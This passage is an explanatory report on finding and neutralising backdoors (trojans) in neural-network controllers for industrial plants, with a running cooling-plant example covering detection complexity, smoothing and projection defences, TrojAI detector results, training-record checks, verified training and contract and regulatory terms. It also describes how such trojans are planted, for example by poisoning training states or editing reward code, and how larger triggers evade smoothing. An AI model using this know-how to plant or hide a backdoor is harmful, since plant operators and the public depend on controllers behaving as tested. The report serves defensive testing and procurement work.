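A tester who had the weights could try to calculate whether a controller contains a trojan. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) analyses how hard this is for ReLU networks, a very common type in which each unit outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. For a controller, the question is whether some readings can be fixed at trigger values that force a particular output, whatever the other readings are. Wurm proves that this problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete if each trigger value comes from a finite list.

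Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no problems by how hard it is to check a claimed answer. In the class NP, every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, such as a completed sudoku. In co-NP, every "no" has such a proof. For example, a single set of readings that stops the pump refutes the claim that it never stops. In $\Sigma_2^P$, one level higher, every "yes" has a short proof, but checking it can be a co-NP problem. A trigger can be written down, for example, but checking that it works for all values of the other readings is a co-NP problem. A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class.

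Tools exist for proving that small input changes don't alter a network's output, which is a co-NP problem. According to Wurm, no method that calls such a tool a moderate number of times can find every trigger, unless several complexity classes that most theorists believe are different turn out to be the same.

This describes the worst case and how the difficulty grows with size. The cooling plant has only ten readings. With 20 possible values per reading, there are 33.6 million ways to choose four readings and fix their values. If a verifier took one second to check each combination, a hundred machines would finish in four days. The verifier could take far longer on a large network, and a black-box tester can't run it.

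Wurm also warns against searching over continuous trigger values when the real ones are discrete. In one small example, a clean network appears to contain a trigger, but only at an intermediate value that no real trigger could take. This may explain why some reconstruction methods return triggers that nobody inserted. For a plant, searching only values that the sensors can report avoids this problem.

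### What changes in a plant

None of these papers is about plant controllers. They focus on classifiers, but the signature proof by Goldwasser and colleagues uses a model with a continuous output between −1 and 1, which could represent a pump speed. The conditions on the inputs matter more than the focus on classifiers. The points below are arguments, and no published theorem establishes them for controllers.

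The proof requires an input longer than the signature. A common type of signature has 512 bits, while ten 12-bit readings contain only 120, so with that signature the theorem doesn't cover a memoryless cooling controller that takes ten readings. It could cover one that has memory or 50 sensors. A trojan that the theorem doesn't cover can still be hard to find. There is no such proof for a trojan triggered by a fixed 60-bit secret, but guessing the secret by querying a single software copy of the controller would take millions of years.

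Sensor noise can also stop a trigger from working. If a trigger needs 100 exact bits and noise flips each of them 1% of the time, all 100 are right in only 37% of attempts. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that an attacker can make the trigger less sensitive to small disturbances, but this uses more of the input. An attacker who alters the data after it leaves the sensors avoids the noise entirely, so noise is a better defence against someone who manipulates a sensor physically, such as by warming a thermometer, than against someone who has broken into the network.

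The weather will never produce a valid signature by chance, so the attacker must control the readings when the trojan activates. That attacker could also fool a clean controller, for instance by reporting that the water is cold when it is hot. The trojan still gives the attacker an advantage, because the readings that trigger it can stay close to the true ones. Comparing the readings with a second thermometer would catch the false water temperature but might miss the trigger.

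The proofs assume that the tester has never seen the trigger. Once an attacker uses it, the plant's logs contain the harmful commands, and the proofs do not rule out a monitor detecting them.

### Adding noise to the readings

Goldwasser and colleagues show that an operator who has the weights can't always erase a trojan by training the network a little further, because every neural network has an equivalent of similar size that such training leaves unchanged.

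They propose randomised smoothing instead, which works with black-box access. The operator sends the controller many slightly altered copies of the current readings and averages the commands:

$$
\tilde{\pi}(s)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi(s+\delta_i),
$$

where each $\delta_i$ is random noise. The protection doesn't depend on how the controller works inside. Suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every reading, measured as a share of the sensor's range. If the attacker moves the readings by a distance $r$, the average over many copies changes by at most

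$$
100\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right)
$$

percentage points, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 4 points if $r$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, but 38 points if $r$ equals $\sigma$ and 95 points if it is four times as large. The operator therefore needs an upper limit on the size of the trigger. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger.

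More noise gives more protection but makes the controller respond less sharply. Suppose the clean controller raises the pump speed from 0 to 100% as the supply water warms from 6 °C to 8 °C, and the water temperature sensor has a range of 40 °C. Suppose also that the attacker has set six readings to the middle of their trigger windows, each of which spans 5% of the sensor's range.

| Noise (σ, share of range) | Noisy copies that still activate the trojan | Pump response at 7 °C |
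|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 50 points per °C |
| 1% | 93% | 49 points per °C |
| 2.5% | 10% | 34 points per °C |
| 5% | 0.3% | 19 points per °C |
| 10% | 0.006% | 10 points per °C |

At 5% noise, the trojan has almost no effect on the average, but the water has to warm 2.6 times as much for the same change in pump speed. The operator can avoid most of this loss of sensitivity by using less noise where precision matters. With 1% noise on the supply temperature and 5% on the other readings, fewer than 1% of the copies activate the trojan, and the pump responds almost as sharply as before.

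Smoothing works best against the triggers that random testing is least likely to find. At 5% noise, 38% of the copies still activate a trigger that depends on a single reading, but random queries find such a trigger within a minute. If the attacker widens the six windows to 20% of the range, 76% of the copies activate the trojan, but random queries to the real device would then find it in about 13 hours.

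For a controller without memory, a short calculation extends this trade-off to triggers of any shape. The noise spreads the copies over a region of the input space, so a trigger that catches many of them must have a certain minimum volume. If a share $p$ of the copies activates the trojan and there are $d$ readings, the trigger probability under uniform random queries satisfies

$$
\varepsilon \ge p\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\sigma^{d},
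$$

as long as no reading is close to the end of its range. Suppose that the operator uses the median command instead of the average, so that the trojan needs about half of the copies to take control. With ten readings and 5% noise, $\varepsilon$ is then at least one in 2.1 billion. A software copy can make enough random queries for 95% detection in about a week. (With only 1% noise on the supply temperature, it takes five weeks.)

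A trojan in such a controller can therefore rarely survive both a long random test and smoothing, even if its trigger is cryptographic. The signature theorem still holds, but ten blurred readings cannot hold a signature. The argument assumes that the tester recognises an activation and that the copy matches the device. It also fails for controllers with many more readings, because each additional reading makes the minimum trigger probability about eight times smaller. With 50 readings, no feasible test would be long enough.

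Smoothing is also slow on the device, which would need 100 seconds to process 100 noisy sets of readings. A software copy can process them in a hundredth of a second, so the operator would have to run the plant from the copy. If the individual commands scatter by 20 points, the average of 100 of them is typically off by 2 points, which makes the pump speed jitter slightly. A controller with memory needs a separate copy for each noisy set of readings, because the extra queries would otherwise disturb what it has stored.

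### Removing unfamiliar combinations of readings

Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, alter the readings more selectively. The operator records readings while no trigger is present and finds the subspace they occupy, which for two readings could be a line. The defence then replaces each new set of readings with the nearest point in that subspace and passes that point to the controller.

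In the cooling plant, for example, the tower water might always be about 5 °C warmer than the outdoor air. If an attacker reports 25 °C outdoors and 10 °C in the tower, the nearest normal combination is 15 °C and 20 °C, so the controller receives those values instead of the trigger.

The guarantee assumes that the trigger works only through directions outside the safe subspace. A combination of ordinary readings that lies inside it would pass through unchanged. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable total reward, the method needs on the order of

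$$
\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}
$$

clean observations, where $D$ is the number of readings and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose that the controller looks about 100 seconds ahead, so that $\gamma$ is 0.99, and that the operator accepts a loss of a tenth of the maximum reward. With ten readings and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives 10 million observations, or 116 days of operation, before any constant factor. In practice, far fewer are probably enough to find a subspace of ten readings.

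Projection causes almost no delay, since it takes only a few multiplications, but it makes control worse when something in the plant breaks. If the tower fan fails and the tower's water reaches 35 °C on a 15 °C day, the controller receives readings of 27.5 °C for the water and 22.5 °C for the air, and does too little about the fault. An operator could limit this danger by setting an alarm to go off whenever projection changes a reading by a large amount.

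### Working out the command from other readings

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that an operator can sometimes remove a trojan that nobody can detect. Their method relies on the correct answers following a simple pattern, and assumes nothing about how the attacker built the network. If the correct command $f$ is a linear function of the readings, for instance, then

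$$
f(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f(s+r)+f(s-r)\bigr)
$$

for any shift $r$. The operator never sends the controller the actual readings $s$, which may contain a trigger. Instead, the operator picks a large random shift, queries the two shifted points and averages the answers. If the trigger is rare, both points almost certainly miss it. Repeating this with several shifts and taking the median guards against an unlucky pair.

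Unlike smoothing, this approach doesn't need a limit on trigger size, but the correct behaviour must be simple over a wide range. The paper covers functions close to linear or polynomial ones, and gives a more resource-intensive method for functions that a few dominant frequencies describe well. All of its methods need only black-box access.

Ten pairs take 20 queries, or two milliseconds on a software copy and 20 seconds on the device. The loss of control quality could be much more serious. Suppose the correct fan speed rises by 4 points per °C and reaches its maximum of 100% at 30 °C outdoors. At 30 °C, shifting the temperature by 10 °C in each direction gives answers of 60% and 100%, so the fan runs at the average, 80%, when it should run at full speed. Starting a second chiller causes similar errors. A more basic objection is that if the correct command were linear, the operator could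 fit a linear controller to the logs and do without the sealed one.

### Replanning after a match

The replanning step in Plan2Cleanse leaves the trojan in place but overrides its commands. Chen and colleagues record the trigger regions their search finds, and during operation their program compares incoming events with this record. When an event matches, the program runs a short search in the simulator and replaces the controller's action with a safer one. In the humanoid games, this raised the win rate from 35% to 53%, which is about what an agent should achieve against an equal opponent. The defence depends on triggers the search has already found, so it offers no protection against a signature trojan.

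The cooling plant would need a longer search than a wrestling match, because a wrong command takes minutes to affect the water temperature. Comparing 200 possible command sequences over the next ten minutes means simulating 120,000 seconds of operation. At a millisecond per simulated second, one processor would finish in two minutes, and the water takes about seven minutes to overheat after the compressor stops. With 120 processors, the search would fit into the controller's one-second cycle. A 0.01-second cycle would allow only ten simulated steps.

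An operator who still has the plant's old rule-based controller could switch to it whenever a known trigger appears. This needs no simulator and causes almost no delay. The plant would lose the learned controller's energy savings until the operator switched back.

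## What each further kind of access would reveal

Smoothing and replanning help an operator who never sees inside the controller. With more access, the operator could find some trojans that black-box tests miss, although no kind of access would reveal every trojan. The best evidence comes from agents in small simulated worlds, where detectors that use a network's weights or gradients separate most trojaned agents from clean ones. No published study appears to have tested these detectors on plant controllers.

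### A fast copy and unclipped outputs

A tester who has a software copy of the controller and can reset it can hit the cooling plant's six-reading trigger in hours instead of years, and the tree search by Chen and colleagues becomes practical. Testing the copy still won't reveal a trigger that needs all ten readings, or a trojan that the vendor left out of the copy.

The vendor could also expose the commands the network computes before clipping. Suppose that on a hot afternoon the network computes a pump speed of 108%, and a partly matched trigger raises this to 130%. After clipping, the tester sees 100% in both cases and misses a difference that could have guided a search for the trigger.

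Unclipped outputs also let the tester measure how strongly each command depends on each reading. The tester raises one reading slightly, lowers it slightly and records the change in the three commands. Doing this for all ten readings takes 20 queries and gives 30 slopes for one state of the plant. Covering 1,000 states takes 20,000 queries, which would run in 5.6 hours on the device and two seconds on the copy. Clipping would spoil the measurement, because a command stuck at 100% can show no change even when the unclipped output changes.

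It isn't known how much unclipped outputs improve detection by themselves. They don't help at all against a hand-written switch that hasn't fired yet.

### Gradients and universal trojan signatures

A gradient gives the same slopes, calculated exactly from the network instead of estimated from queries. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so at two queries per number, one gradient replaces about 300,000 queries. For the cooling plant, it replaces 20. Gradient access therefore helps the operator of a small controller much less than one might expect from the literature on image classifiers, unless the device rounds its outputs so coarsely that small changes disappear.

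With gradients, a tester can reconstruct triggers by starting from ordinary inputs and repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that makes the output worse. TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, compared many detectors of this and other kinds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, calls trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in its competitions, especially as the networks got larger. Like guided search, trigger reconstruction should do badly against a trojan that has no effect until its trigger is complete.

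Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, use gradients without looking for the trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, the detector works as follows:

1. It collects ordinary states in which no trigger is present.
2. For each state, it calculates the slopes of the agent's outputs with respect to its inputs. The outputs are a score for each possible action and an estimate of how good the current state is.
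3. It adds a measure of how undecided the agent is between actions.
4. It passes all of this to a classifier trained on agents known to be clean or trojaned.

The idea is that a trojan distorts what an agent has learned about danger, even when the trigger is absent. In the LavaWorld test, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal and dies if it enters a lava square. A clean agent's slopes showed that lava made it less likely to make the fatal move. A trojaned agent had been rewarded in training for entering lava when the trigger was present, and its slopes showed no such effect.

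The detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 on LavaWorld, where the trigger multiplies every number in the agent's view by a constant and adds another. It reached 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld without any tuning for the new environment, even though that world places lava at random and has a very different trigger, a cross of five lava squares that could occur naturally. However, both worlds are small grids, and both trojans send the agent into lava. Acharya and colleagues also report success with modified network architectures, but all of these changes are much smaller than a move from grids to pumps.

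An operator with access only to unclipped outputs could imitate part of this detector, because 20 queries give the slopes of the commands. The operator would still lack the slopes of the state estimate. Many training algorithms compute this estimate in a separate network that the finished controller doesn't need, so the vendor may never have delivered that network. The operator would also need clean and trojaned shadow models of the cooling plant to train the classifier.

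### Weights and activations

With the weights, a tester can look for trojans without running the controller. Reese and colleagues found that this analysis is fast and works best on small networks when the tester has reference networks for comparison. It works much less well on large networks, where the trojan's effect on the weights is hard to distinguish from all the other effects. The result for small networks is encouraging for plants, whose controllers can be tiny. A network with ten inputs, two inner layers of 64 neurons and three outputs has 5,059 weights, including the constant each neuron adds.

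*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies a very simple classifier, which adds up numbers derived from the weights, to TrojAI's challenges, including those on reinforcement learning. Swapping two neurons in a layer rearranges the weights but leaves the controller's behaviour unchanged. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ equivalent orderings, so any detector that uses the weights needs features that don't depend on the order.

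The best evidence of what full access to a policy can achieve comes from TrojAI's later reinforcement-learning rounds, where teams could combine weights, gradients and trial runs as they liked.

| Round | Agents | Detectors counted | Mean AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

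These averages are inflated because they exclude every detector that scored below a minimum. In Colorful Memory, the agent must remember an object from the first room and find its match at the end of a corridor. The wall colours act as the trigger. Safety Gymnasium is a physics simulation and the closest of the three to real machinery.

An AUROC of 0.95 is too low for an acceptance test. If the scores of clean and trojaned agents follow normal distributions of equal width, a detector with this AUROC catches only half of the trojans when it's allowed to flag 1% of clean controllers, and 22% when it's allowed to flag 0.1%. Under the same assumption, even the AUROC of 0.989 from Randomized LavaWorld means catching 82% of trojans at 1% false alarms and 56% at 0.1%.

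The detailed results are less encouraging than the averages. One Colorful Memory agent, whose trigger was a particular pattern of wall colours, fooled 12 of the 17 detectors. Detectors were also less accurate on agents that did their job well. They were right about 85% of the time on the Colorful Memory agents with the highest rewards and 95% of the time on the rest, and Safety Gymnasium showed a similar gap. A vendor selling a controller for a chemical plant will presumably have trained it properly, so the lower figures seem more relevant to an operator.

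Reese and colleagues also found that a technique developed for one type of network often fails on another, and that moving to a new domain took the teams considerable work. In a round on networks that recognise Windows malware, no detector met the usual minimum. After the evaluators lowered that minimum, the five that qualified had a mean AUROC of 0.72. Plant control would be another new domain, and its first results could be equally poor.

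Activations, the values inside a network as it processes an input, can help distinguish a trojan from an ordinary weakness. Image classifiers develop "natural trojans" on their own, for instance by associating cows with grass. Ex-Ray, a method in the TrojAI report, identifies the neurons that distinguish two classes of ordinary pictures and the neurons that a suspected trigger affects. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger probably exploits a natural difference between the classes. Adding this check to an existing scanner raised its accuracy by 17–41%. An operator might similarly compare the neurons that respond during a suspicious rollout with those that respond to hot weather at full load. If they are the same, the controller may just handle heat badly.

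A trojan could also be a hand-written switch in the code around a clean network, where inspecting the weights would not reveal it. The operator therefore needs that code too, so that an engineer can check it. The white-box undetectable trojans that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed would remain hidden even then.

### Estimating harm with an internal probe

Srivastava offers a formula for what internal access is worth. It assumes that the tester has a probe, which is a program that looks inside the controller and guesses whether the present input has activated a trojan. The probe recognises a share $\alpha_1$ of triggered inputs and correctly clears a share $\alpha_0$ of normal ones. Its quality is $\gamma=\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1$, which is 0 for a probe that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. To estimate the controller's average loss in service to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a probability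 of failure of at most $\eta$, the theorem says that this many samples are enough:

$$
m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_R^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}.
$$

The tester needs that many samples from service and the same number from testing. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, $\gamma$ is 0.8. An estimate to within 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, then takes about 62,000 samples of each kind, or 17 hours for each kind at one sample a second. With a probe that is right 60% of the time, the tester needs 16 times as many.

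The formula doesn't depend on the trigger probability $\varepsilon$, so it avoids the query counts for rare triggers, but only if the samples from service reflect how often the attacker uses the trigger. A dormant trojan contributes nothing to these samples, and a rarely used one takes many samples to measure. If the trojan is active for one minute a day and the operator wants to estimate that time to within half a minute, the formula gives 1.3 billion samples, or 40 years of operation.

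A more basic difficulty is obtaining the probe. The formula works only if $\gamma$ is greater than zero, and the tester has to know the probe's error rates to compute the estimate. Measuring how many triggered inputs a probe recognises requires triggered inputs, which the operator doesn't have. Trojaned shadow models could supply useful ones if the vendor's trojan resembles theirs.

The number 18 is only a rough guide, because part of the proof counts every sample toward the average loss on flagged inputs, although only the flagged samples contribute to it. An operator who can directly measure the loss on each sample from service doesn't need a probe, since averaging about 740 independent measurements gives the same accuracy as the 62,000. A probe is therefore most useful for harm that takes time to show, such as wear on a compressor.

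### Training data, rewards and the simulator

Access to the training data lets the operator look for the examples that taught the controller its trojan. In the TrojDRL attack on Atari games, poisoning one training state in 4,000 was enough to implant a trojan. By the basic rule for random queries, a sample of 12,000 states would have a 95% chance of containing at least one poisoned state, but the person checking the sample would still have to recognise it.

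The readings in the training data may all look normal. A reinforcement-learning agent generates its data by acting in a simulator, and Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker often only has to change the reward. Their cross of lava squares works this way, since the pattern can occur in the ordinary world. For the cooling plant, a few lines in the reward code could give the controller extra reward for stopping the pump whenever four ordinary readings coincide. The operator should therefore ask for the reward code too, and recalculate each recorded reward from the vendor's stated formula. A computer can check every step in the record, so the operator doesn't need to sample.

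The simulator and the training recipe also solve the worst problem with shadow models, which is that they may differ from the vendor's controller for reasons other than a trojan. The operator could check the simulator for the kind of tampering that Rathbun and colleagues demonstrated, then train 200 clean controllers exactly as the vendor says it trained the original. An operator who can do this might install one of those 200 instead, so the vendor has a commercial reason to withhold the simulator and recipe.

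Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that an attacker can add a trojan to a finished controller without any access to its training data. Clean training data therefore doesn't show that the delivered controller is free of trojans. The operator also needs evidence that the weights in the device are the ones that training produced. The vendor could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ends, so that the operator can compare it with the fingerprint of the delivered weights. That protects against an intruder in the supply chain, but a dishonest vendor could alter the weights before publishing the fingerprint.

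### The training record

A full training record includes copies of the network saved at different stages of training, along with its rewards, errors and settings at each stage. It might show when the network learned a trojan.

In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that loss-landscape sharpness may be a sign of a trojan. Sharpness measures how steeply the training error rises when the weights change slightly. To plant a trojan, an attacker typically trains the network on a few rare examples with large rewards, and fitting these requires abrupt local changes in the weights.

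The study covered 14,664 cases on nine control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated robot run, using four published attacks and 47 trojans. Training methods also varied, because the study's main aim was to test how techniques that preserve an agent's ability to learn affect trojans. The gap between the highest and lowest sharpness during training was 635% larger under attack than in normal training. The corresponding gap was 99% larger for the size of the weights and 19% larger for a measure of how varied the network's internal representations are. Excess sharpness appeared both when the attacker interfered from the start and when they retrained a finished agent.

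Ma and colleagues propose sharpness as a basis for detection but didn't build a detector, so there is no detection rate or AUROC to compare with the TrojAI figures. They also didn't test whether an alarm threshold set on one task works on another. They expect this to be difficult because normal sharpness varies considerably between tasks and may have other causes that are not yet well understood. For a cooling plant, the sensible reference for normal sharpness would be the operator's own clean training runs in the same simulator.

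Sharpness-aware minimisation, a legitimate training method, also removes the signal. It steers a network towards weights where small changes have little effect, and it reduced the sharpness caused by trojans to about 2% on average. It made some trojans stronger too. On the robot tasks, it raised the attack's success rate from 0.178 to 0.326 when the attacker retrained a finished agent. A vendor may have good reasons to use it, so its presence in the record shows only that low sharpness is not reassuring.

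Another weakness of the record is that the vendor writes it. A dishonest vendor could train two controllers, deliver the trojaned one and hand over the record of the other. An attacker who edits the weights after training also leaves no trace in the record. The most convincing check is to rerun the training from the recorded starting point and see whether it produces the delivered weights. Rounding errors can make even an honest rerun produce different weights, so the vendor has to keep the software versions, the hardware and the order of the calculations the same.

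### Verified training

In verified training, the vendor proves that it produced the delivered controller by running an agreed algorithm on agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to keep the vendor from rigging the random numbers. The buyer can supply them, the vendor can prove that it drew them fairly, or a group of servers can produce them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. In a simple version of the joint method, the operator and the vendor each pick a secret number and publish a fingerprint of it. Once both fingerprints are public, the two sides reveal their numbers and add them, keeping only a fixed number of final digits. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number. For the cooling plant, this should happen after the vendor has fixed the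 data and the code, so that the vendor can't adjust them to suit the random numbers.

Verified training would rule out switched records, later changes to the weights and any trojan that depends on rigged randomness. It would not catch a trojan in the specification. If the reward code gives a reward for stopping the pump under four ordinary conditions, the vendor can train on it faithfully and supply a valid proof. Goldwasser and colleagues recognise this limit. The approach suits a buyer who needs only computing power, and they consider the problem considerably harder when the vendor also provides the expertise. Most plant operators need that expertise, because they buy a controller so that somebody else will design the simulator and the reward.

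### Arrangements that protect the vendor

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that queries alone can give misleading results and do little to explain a failure. Access to weights, activations and gradients allows stronger attacks and closer study of how a system works. Outside-the-box access, their term for access to code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results, helps auditors examine the development process and target their tests. They also want auditors to state what access they had, because readers can't interpret an audit's results without knowing this.

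For a small controller, access to code and training records seems easier to justify than access to gradients, which 20 queries can approximate. Access to weights falls in between, because the TrojAI results are good but come from artificial environments.

A vendor can reply that disclosure would endanger its trade secrets and its customers' data, and would also create a security risk. That risk is serious, because a thief who has the weights can search without time pressure for readings that make even a clean controller fail.

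The trade-secret argument is weaker than it looks, at least for a small network. The cooling plant's controller returns three numbers per query, so about 1,700 queries return as many numbers as the network has weights. A buyer who can send 86,400 queries a day could probably use the responses to train a decent imitation for ordinary conditions. The simulator, the reward and the data are harder to imitate, so the vendor has more reason to protect them.

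Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards to address such objections. Several arrangements could give an operator useful evidence without the vendor handing over its files, though whether the operator can insist on any of them depends on contract and law.

A third-party laboratory could receive everything under a confidentiality agreement, run the tests and report only the results. It could also repeat the training, which might take an hour for a small controller. A laboratory that tests for many vendors would gradually collect the many clean controllers needed to establish a low false-alarm rate. But holding many vendors' secrets would make it a tempting target, and its verdict would apply only to the version it tested.

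With escrow, a neutral agent keeps a sealed copy of the weights, code and training record and releases it if an agreed event occurs, such as an unexplained shutdown or the vendor's bankruptcy. The copy helps investigators after an incident but doesn't prevent the first incident. The agent should check at deposit that the copy has the same fingerprint as the controller in the plant, or the operator may discover years later that the vendor deposited something else.

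A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The vendor sends in encrypted weights, the operator sends in a test program that both sides have inspected, and only the agreed result comes out. The chip signs a statement identifying the program that ran. The two sides have to keep the result small, because an enclave that released slopes freely would give away much of the network. Each set of slopes for the cooling plant contains 30 numbers, so 169 sets contain more numbers than the network has weights. A verdict, or a trigger that the operator can replay on the device, reveals far less. Both sides have to trust the chip's maker, and the operator still needs proof that the plant runs the weights that were tested.

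Cryptographic proofs of training could remove the need to trust a laboratory or a chip, but they require a lot of computing. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the vendor's work as considerably more than honest training, but give no figure. The multiple depends on the proof system and the network. As an illustration, a multiple of 1,000 would turn an hour of training into about 42 days of computing on one machine, which a vendor might accept for a final version but not for a controller that it retrains every day. Repeating the training in a laboratory or an enclave would take far less computing, so for small controllers a proof makes sense mainly when the two sides can't agree on anyone to trust.

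The levels of access compare as follows. A tester can combine them, and at most plants will have to.

| Access | Test gained | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast software copy with reset | Millions of random queries; guided search through rollouts | Very rare triggers; differences between the copy and the device |
| Outputs before clipping | Partial responses that clipping would hide; estimated slopes | Trojans that stay silent until the trigger is complete |
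| Gradients | Faster trigger reconstruction; universal trojan signatures | Sharp switches; no results on plant controllers |
| Weights, activations and code | Weight classifiers; internal probes; a search for hand-written switches | White-box undetectable trojans; too many false alarms |
| Training data, rewards and simulator | Search for tampered examples and rewards; closely matched shadow models | Trojans added after training |
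| Full training record | Sharpness during training; a repeat of the training | Forged records; training methods that flatten the signal |
| Verified training with independent randomness | Proof that the agreed procedure produced the delivered weights | Trojans in the agreed reward, data or simulator; cost |

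## What contracts and regulation let an operator demand

An operator who wants more than black-box access usually has to get it from the vendor by contract, and has the most leverage before signing. As of October 2026, none of the main European and North American rules entitles a plant operator to a controller's weights or the vendor's training data, or explicitly requires a trojan test. Certifiers and public authorities can sometimes see more than the operator can, but most of that access begins in December 2027.

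### Terms to settle before buying

The most useful contract term is probably one that gives the operator a software copy of the controller that can be reset to a saved state. The contract should also let the operator set the copy's clock, read its commands before clipping and run many instances at once. For the cooling plant's six-reading trigger, a copy cuts the testing time from six years to a little over five hours.

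The operator then has to check that the copy matches the device. Sending the same 86,400 random readings to both takes a day and should expose an outdated copy. But this test would almost certainly miss a trojan triggered by six readings if a dishonest vendor had left it out of the copy.

The contract needs to fix the software version by listing the exact code, weights and settings in the device, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each. The operator shouldn't rely only on the device to report these fingerprints, because software that hides a trojan can also report the expected values. An operator could ask for a way to read the device's storage directly, or for the right to have a laboratory open one unit picked at random.

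Any update can bring in a new trojan. The contract should require advance notice, a test copy of the new version and the right to keep running the old one until testing ends. Testing is easier with both versions because the operator can compare their commands. If the vendor describes an update as a fix to the network connection, the commands should be identical, and a single difference is enough reason to stop the installation. With a copy of each version running side by side, testing 190 million random readings takes the same five hours as the original test, and would reveal even a slightly wrong command from a six-reading trigger with 95% probability. After retraining, small differences will appear everywhere, so the operator has to set a threshold. A vendor that retrains every day leaves no time for thorough tests, so the operator might insist on monthly versions.

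Software licences often forbid reverse engineering, and some forbid customers from publishing test results. A buyer should get written permission to send any input, including physically impossible ones, and to share a failing input with regulators, a laboratory and other customers. The buyer should delay publishing a failing input, because a trigger that works at one plant probably works at every plant with the same controller. Security researchers commonly give software vendors 90 days before publishing a flaw, but a plant that installs firmware only during its yearly shutdown may need longer.

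The operator should also ask for a written account of who trained the controller, which simulator, data, reward and pre-trained components they used, and which subcontractors had access. The operator can use these details to build shadow models that resemble the controller. If the vendor won't give the operator the simulator or the data, the contract can name a laboratory or an escrow agent to receive them instead.

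All of these tests take time, which an ordinary acceptance period may not allow for. A query budget in the contract prevents an argument about this later. For the cooling plant it might look like this, with the tester drawing the random readings after delivery:

| Acceptance test | Amount | Time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random queries to the software copy | 190 million | 5.3 hours |
| Guided search with one-hour rollouts of the copy | 1,000 rollouts | 1 hour |
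| The same random readings to the device and the copy | 86,400 | 24 hours |
| Random variations of the half-hour standard test, on the device | 30 runs | 15 hours |

The device is busy for 39 hours, a modest demand for equipment that may stay in service for 15 years. The work on the copy can run at the same time.

The contract also has to define failure. It could count any reproducible stop of the pumps under full load as a defect, whatever the cause. A clause that lets the buyer reject a controller "containing a trojan" is nearly useless, because a failing input doesn't prove that somebody planted the behaviour. The vendor would have, say, 30 days to explain the stop, and if the explanation was unconvincing, an independent laboratory would receive the weights and the training record. Vendors should find this clause easier to accept because they would disclose their secrets only after a concrete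 failure.

### What published guidance asks for

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners supports several of these terms. It advises operators to negotiate contracts in which vendors give explicit details of their products' AI features, including where the models are hosted. It also recommends asking for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. The minimum contents of this list are the same for AI as for other software, so it may identify a network file without describing how the network behaves.

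Other parts of the guidance are more relevant to trojan testing. It says operators should run early tests on dedicated equipment and later ones with hardware in the loop, and that virtualised controllers can speed this up where physical effects don't matter. Operators should also audit the security of AI systems or obtain proof that the vendor does, and log inputs and outputs with timestamps, which an operator needs to replay a day of service on a test bench. The operator should decide when to switch AI features off, and the plant should be able to go back to conventional automation.

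CISA also wants vendors to tell customers if they find any indication that the AI can take inappropriate action. This would help when an honest vendor discovers a trojan after delivery, but not when the vendor doesn't know about the trojan or planted it.

The guidance is voluntary. It recommends regular red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and mentions data poisoning among the threats, but it doesn't describe a trojan test or recommend that vendors provide weights. It warns that current international AI standards mostly concern office and business IT rather than plants.

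IEC 62443-4-1, published in 2018, is an international standard for the secure development of industrial control products. It requires the vendor to analyse threats, protect its development environment, check components it buys from others, and test the product. The tests include attempts to break in and fuzzing, which sends the product malformed or unexpected inputs. The standard also specifies how independent the testers must be from the developers.

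A buyer can learn something about the vendor's process from a certificate under this standard, but very little about a particular network. The standard has no requirements specific to weights, rewards or training data. Fuzzing mostly detects crashes and broken communication, so a controller that responds to a trigger with a valid command to stop the pump would pass. A buyer could close part of this gap with a contract that requires the vendor to handle its training data, reward code and weights under the same controls as its source code. A certified vendor already has these controls, so extending them should cost much less than creating new ones. This would make tampering by an outsider or a single employee harder, but would do little against a vendor whose management wants the trojan.

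### Testing without the vendor's permission

In the EU, an operator may have a right to run black-box tests even if the licence forbids it. Article 5(3) of the Software Directive (2009/24/EC) lets anyone entitled to use a copy of a program observe, study or test how it functions, in order to work out the ideas behind it, while running it as the licence permits. Sending readings to a controller and recording its commands seems to fit that description well. Article 8 voids contract terms that contradict Article 5(3).

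The right does not oblige the vendor to supply a software copy, a reset function or a faster interface. It is also unclear whether a network's weights count as a computer program. If they don't, the vendor may rely on trade-secret law. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) permits people to test and take apart products they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to, which a contract can create.

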